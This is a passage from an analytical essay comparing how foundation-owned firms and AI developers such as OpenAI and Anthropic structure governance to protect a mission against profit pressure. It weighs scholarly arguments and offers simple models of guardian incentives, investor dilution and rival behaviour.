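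Most of the long-lived companies can fulfil their owners' missions just by making money. Eldar and Ørberg class Hershey, Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Zeiss as income-generating, and they record no social mission for the last three as businesses. They class Patagonia as both income-generating and socially oriented. Anthropic, and OpenAI as it was before October 2025, count as socially oriented. The old foundations are therefore good evidence that a legal structure can stop control of a company from passing to others for a very long time, but weak evidence that it can make a company give up profit.

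Zeiss fits this classification badly, because Ernst Abbe's statute gives the company duties to its staff that the company itself has to pay for. Among the older cases, these duties come closest to a mission that costs the business something, and some are specific enough that a worker can check whether the company is meeting them. But they did not protect the forced labourers of the Nazi period.

It is also unclear whether foundation-owned companies behave better in ordinary times. Eldar and Ørberg compare staff ratings on the review site Glassdoor, where foundation-owned IKEA scored 3.8 out of five and the retailer Target 3.6, while foundation-owned Carlsberg scored 3.7 and the brewer Heineken 4.3. They also cite research by David Schröder and Steen Thomsen that found high environmental and social ratings at foundation-controlled firms, but they doubt that such ratings measure real benefits.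 That doubt is reasonable, but four Glassdoor scores are not much better evidence.

Eldar and Ørberg suspect that OpenAI has changed from one type to the other. The foundation now owns about a quarter of a company with no cap on profits, and it plans to spend the proceeds on causes such as disease research. Fried and Reiter still see a severe conflict, because the foundation's mission may require it to stop lucrative work. Both descriptions fit parts of the new structure. If the foundation comes to care more about its income than about how the company behaves, it might keep its power for a century, as Carlsberg's foundation has, because it would seldom want anything that investors oppose.

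### Purpose in place of shareholders

Shareholders have a reason to watch managers because waste costs them money. Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose can replace much of this oversight, because it gives managers a direction, makes staff willing to work harder for less pay, and gives staff, members and donors a reason to object when leaders stray. They cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which found better financial results where employees saw a clear purpose. This doesn't prove that purpose caused the success, since successful companies may find it easier to persuade staff that their work has a point.

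Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose motivates people only if they believe in it, and that they believe in it when they see the company spend profits on it. A nonprofit has an advantage here because it cannot pay its profits out to owners.

Eldar and Ørberg object that this theory treats Carlsberg like Greyston. Carlsberg's foundation is a nonprofit so that people can trust it to spend the dividends on science, and that purpose has little to do with how Carlsberg brews beer. The objection is strong for the big European foundations. Hwang and Lund concede part of it, acknowledging that some foundations mainly keep control in a founder's family. They cite Rolex, whose foundation exists for "the continuation of Rolex".

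Fried and Reiter also start from the absence of shareholders but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They call self-appointed guardians "agents without principals". Investors cannot dismiss them, and nobody can tie their pay to results because nobody can measure how much they have helped humanity. The usual criticism is that guardians will give way to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter add that they may also intervene too much, harming investors without helping the mission.

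Both failures can have the same cause. Fried and Reiter explain that before 2000, when Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield were large shareholders in their own company, they had reason to pursue an expensive cause only if it was worth more to them than their share of the lost profit. If they owned a fraction s of the company, the cause cost the company C, and they valued it at b, they would act when

b > s × C.

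With a 20 per cent stake, a cause that cost $10 million would have to be worth more than $2 million to them. A guardian without shares has s = 0, so any cause they value at all passes the test, however much investors lose. But guardians also face personal costs, such as lawsuits, hostile colleagues and the loss of their seats. If these costs come to k, the condition becomes

b > s × C + k.

A guardian with no shares may therefore do too much if it has little to fear, or do nothing if it has powerful opponents, even when the mission clearly requires action.

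An override clause like Anthropic's raises k. Fried and Reiter favour such clauses, which they call kill switches. They expect investors not to use the switch when humanity really is at risk, because investors would share the guardians' concern or fear public criticism. This is too optimistic, because in the hardest cases guardians and investors would disagree about whether the danger was real. Investors who thought it imaginary would consider the guardians unreasonable, and Fried and Reiter say that investors are most likely to use the switch against such guardians.

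### A sample of three

Fried and Reiter base their argument on Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. As far as they can tell, no other companies have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. Investors could not remove the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both arrangements broke down.

Two failures out of two sounds conclusive, but it isn't. If only 30 per cent of such arrangements failed, a pair of them would still both fail

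0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent

of the time.

Anthropic's record is even weaker evidence that an override clause helps. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI had outside investors for about four. That makes two failures in 25 company-years, or 8 per cent a year. At that rate, a company with no override clause would have about a

0.92³ ≈ 78 per cent

chance of getting through its first three years without a crisis. Anthropic's trust has existed for little more than three.

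There may also be more than three such companies. Eldar and Ørberg list Cafédirect, which sells fair trade coffee, and Triodos Bank, which lends to social and environmental projects, and both have outside investors. A nonprofit holds a golden share in Cafédirect and can veto changes that might compromise its mission. Another nonprofit holds all the voting shares in Triodos. Fried and Reiter could reply that people who invest in fair trade coffee usually like the mission, so the conflict is mild. That would be fair, but it would mean that the choice of investors matters as well as the power of the guardians.

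The evidence for overreach has another bias. Guardians who do too much end up in court and in the newspapers, but outsiders rarely hear about an objection that guardians decided not to raise. The two crises therefore can't show whether guardians more often do too much or too little.

The eight cases support Fried and Reiter on where the danger lies. Where the mission conflicted sharply with profit, the mission body either lost a confrontation or has not yet faced one in public. Hwang and Lund plausibly explain why a company without powerful shareholders can be well run, but they have much less evidence that it will keep a promise that costs it money.

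### Other reasons the old companies lasted

A list of the companies that charities own today leaves out those they have sold, such as the drug company Wellcome. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, owned all of the company until 1986. Eldar and Ørberg attribute the trust's decision to sell to strong competition, and another drug maker took the company over in 1995. But the sale may have served medical research well, so it wouldn't be right to count it as a failed mission.

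Founders who give away a company usually care about its future already, and they may have hired people who agree with them. A better test would look at companies that came under foundation ownership without anyone there choosing it, which is roughly what happened to a group of savings banks. Hwang and Lund cite Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who found that of 17 savings associations that became foundation-owned stock corporations after 1988, only six survived to 2009. This suggests that foundation ownership does not create stability by itself, but the evidence is limited because the figures include no comparison with other banks and end just after a financial crisis.

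A company's age also matters. Danish foundations typically receive companies that have already survived for decades. OpenAI was a nonprofit from the start and Anthropic set up its trust two years after it was founded, so neither is much like the established firms that do best in the Danish figures.

National law may also explain some of what looks like good character. A Danish government survey found that 64.4 per cent of enterprise foundations gave away nothing in 1982, and that foundations kept 78 per cent of that year's income to build up their own finances. A 1984 law tightened the rules. Eldar and Ørberg describe a later case in which a company wholly owned by a foundation had paid out only 6 per cent of its surplus. The foundation pointed to investments in the business and to the company's direct donations. The regulator replied that the foundation should have used its power as owner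 to secure adequate payouts.

American rules depend much more on how a charity is funded. A charity that relies on one main donor faces prohibitive taxes if it controls a business, with narrow exceptions, while a charity with many donors faces few restrictions and, according to Eldar and Ørberg, very little supervision. OpenAI's nonprofit had enough donors to avoid the strict rules. An American developer can copy a Danish foundation's charter, but it can't recreate the agency that enforces the charter in Denmark.

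### What is different about AI developers

The leading developers need far more outside money than any of the older companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Fried and Reiter. That is about 90 times what Unilever paid for the whole of Ben & Jerry's, before allowing for inflation. A round on those terms sells about 8 per cent of the company, which leaves every existing owner with 92 per cent of their former percentage. After eight such rounds, a founder or charity would have

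0.92⁸ ≈ 51 per cent

of its original percentage. A mission body whose votes come from ordinary shares will therefore lose them as the company grows, even if it never sells any.

Special voting shares, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use, solve that problem, but they don't remove the company's dependence on its investors. Eldar and Ørberg argue that a nonprofit's votes can become "effectively meaningless" when an investor also provides business partnerships and could hire away the staff.

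Investors may accept strict terms early on and resist them later. Hwang and Lund report that Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI even though its profit was capped at $92 billion, about seven times its investment, while venture capitalists usually look for ten times. The cap ended in 2025, after SoftBank had made its removal a condition of new funding.

Staff can also pull a company towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that "superstakeholders", such as employees with shares, will do this at both OpenAI and Anthropic. AI developers are especially exposed to pressure from staff because they rely on a small pool of researchers.

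Employees can also act together much more easily than the scattered shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model, because they know one another and can sign a public letter. Each signature makes it safer for the next person to sign.

Hwang and Lund, by contrast, see the 2023 letter at OpenAI as the staff defending the mission against a board that had acted out of wounded pride. They give two other examples of people trying to hold an organisation to its values. In 2018 more than 450 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and Amazon refused. In 2021 lenders on Kiva, a nonprofit microfinance site, went on strike over its interest rates and executive pay, and Kiva began to report in more detail.

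These examples suggest when such pressure works, though they don't settle what motivated OpenAI's staff. The Kiva lenders could withhold the money the organisation ran on, and OpenAI's staff could stop the company from operating. The Amazon employees were a tiny part of the workforce and wanted the company to give up revenue, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted the same outcome as its largest investor. The real test of whether staff can protect a mission would be a revolt against something profitable. Hwang and Lund accept that pressure from employees can harm an organisation as well as help it.

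Rivals can also undo the benefit of a sacrifice. Suppose that holding back a model would cost a developer $10 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if nobody else released anything similar. If rivals would cause a fraction r of that harm anyway, the developer prevents only

$50 billion × (1 − r).

The sacrifice is worth making when r is 0.5, because it prevents $25 billion of harm. When r is 0.9, it prevents only $5 billion, which is less than the sacrifice costs.

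Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because others will rush to take up whatever those companies abandon. In effect, this assumes that r is close to 1. But r may be much lower for a developer that is well ahead, and a delay of some months could be valuable if it gives others time to prepare. Nobody knows r in advance, though, so a guardian who wants to avoid a fight can always say it is high.

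Finally, AI developers' missions are too broad to check. Eldar and Ørberg think outside bodies can certify a company that serves identifiable people, such as poor borrowers or the long-term unemployed, because an auditor can count them. Responsible AI development has no such beneficiaries. In 2023, OpenAI's directors and the staff who opposed them both appealed to the company's mission, whose wording supported either side.

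### What a developer can adopt, and when

Some of the features that went with lasting mission bodies are cheap for a young company and very expensive for an established one.

| Feature | Before raising capital | After raising capital | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special votes for the mission body | Easy, because the founders own the company | Possible if existing shareholders agree | Investors may pay less, and a bad guardian is hard to remove |
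| No outside investors | Possible for a small company | Practically impossible for a leading developer | The computing power needed to compete |
| An outsider's consent to amendments | Easy to put in the charter | Usually needs a shareholder vote | Mistakes become harder to correct |
| A public official who can enforce the mission | Available to founders who start with a charity | Needs a state willing to sign an agreement | Slower decisions, and an official with other priorities |
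| A mission body with no stake in the profits | Easy | Fairly easy | Fewer candidates who know the business |
| Specific duties that outsiders can check | Cheap to promise, but hard to word well | Investors must accept a cost they can now estimate | The duty may go out of date or help a rival |

OpenAI and Anthropic already have special votes. Anthropic's founders secured just over half of the general votes as it went public, which shows that a company can add special votes late if investors want its shares badly enough. But a majority of board seats can give less control than it seems to. Fried and Reiter found that Anthropic's charter before the listing allowed a private agreement with investors to require that certain decisions be approved by either an investor-chosen director or 61 per cent of the board. The trust's four of the seven seats made up only 57 per cent, so on those decisions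 its directors could have blocked a proposal but not passed one alone.

Of these features, an official enforcer depends most on timing. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI did not deliberately combine powerful guardians with profit-seeking investors. It began as a charity, so the attorneys general of two states were responsible for protecting that charity when its directors later wanted to give up control. A developer that starts as an ordinary company has no charitable assets for attorneys general to protect, but it could still give a named outside organisation the right to sue and the money to do so. This would be inexpensive to arrange at any stage, and the Ben & Jerry's ruling shows why the contract would need to grant that right explicitly.

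Requiring an outsider's consent to amendments is the easiest protection for a small company to copy. A golden share like Cafédirect's lets a company take outside money while a nonprofit can veto changes to its purpose. A larger developer could use one to protect a few clauses, such as a safety duty, without giving the holder any say over products. The holder would need to be reliable, because a veto over amendments doesn't stop the company from breaking a clause if nobody objects.

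The easiest improvement for both OpenAI and Anthropic may be to keep people who profit from the company out of the bodies that protect its mission. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the law guards too much against founders and donors, who often care about the mission, and too little against people with a financial interest in the business. They would bar anyone with such an interest from the nonprofit's board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a reason to extend that rule to employees with shares. Anthropic's trustees would meet the extended rule, but its founders and staff, who can apparently overrule the trustees, would not. At OpenAI, most of the foundation's directors also help run the company they oversee, which makes them less independent whether or not they own shares.

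Specific duties would be harder to negotiate but would do more to prevent quiet drift. A charter could require a developer to give outside evaluators a fixed period with each new model before release, or to use a set share of its computing power for safety research. Outsiders could check whether the company had fulfilled these duties, though fulfilling them wouldn't guarantee that AI benefits humanity. Eldar and Ørberg recommend public disclosure and a supervisor that can punish a nonprofit for neglecting its mission, for instance by removing its board. A company can volunteer the disclosure, but only a government can give a supervisor that power.

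None of these features would stop staff from leaving together. A developer could reduce that risk by paying more in cash and less in shares, or by capping what the shares can earn. This would be easier early on, when most recruits still come for the mission. Hwang and Lund note that OpenAI drew researchers away from better-paid jobs in its early years. Once employees hold valuable shares, changing their pay this way would take away wealth they already count on, and rivals would be glad to hire them.

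The missions that lasted seldom cost the company money, which is the clearest difference between them and the others. An AI developer can copy this only by changing its mission. For example, it could compete like any other business and give its dividends to medical research. That might do a great deal of good, but the company's promise would then cover only how its profits are used, not how it builds AI.
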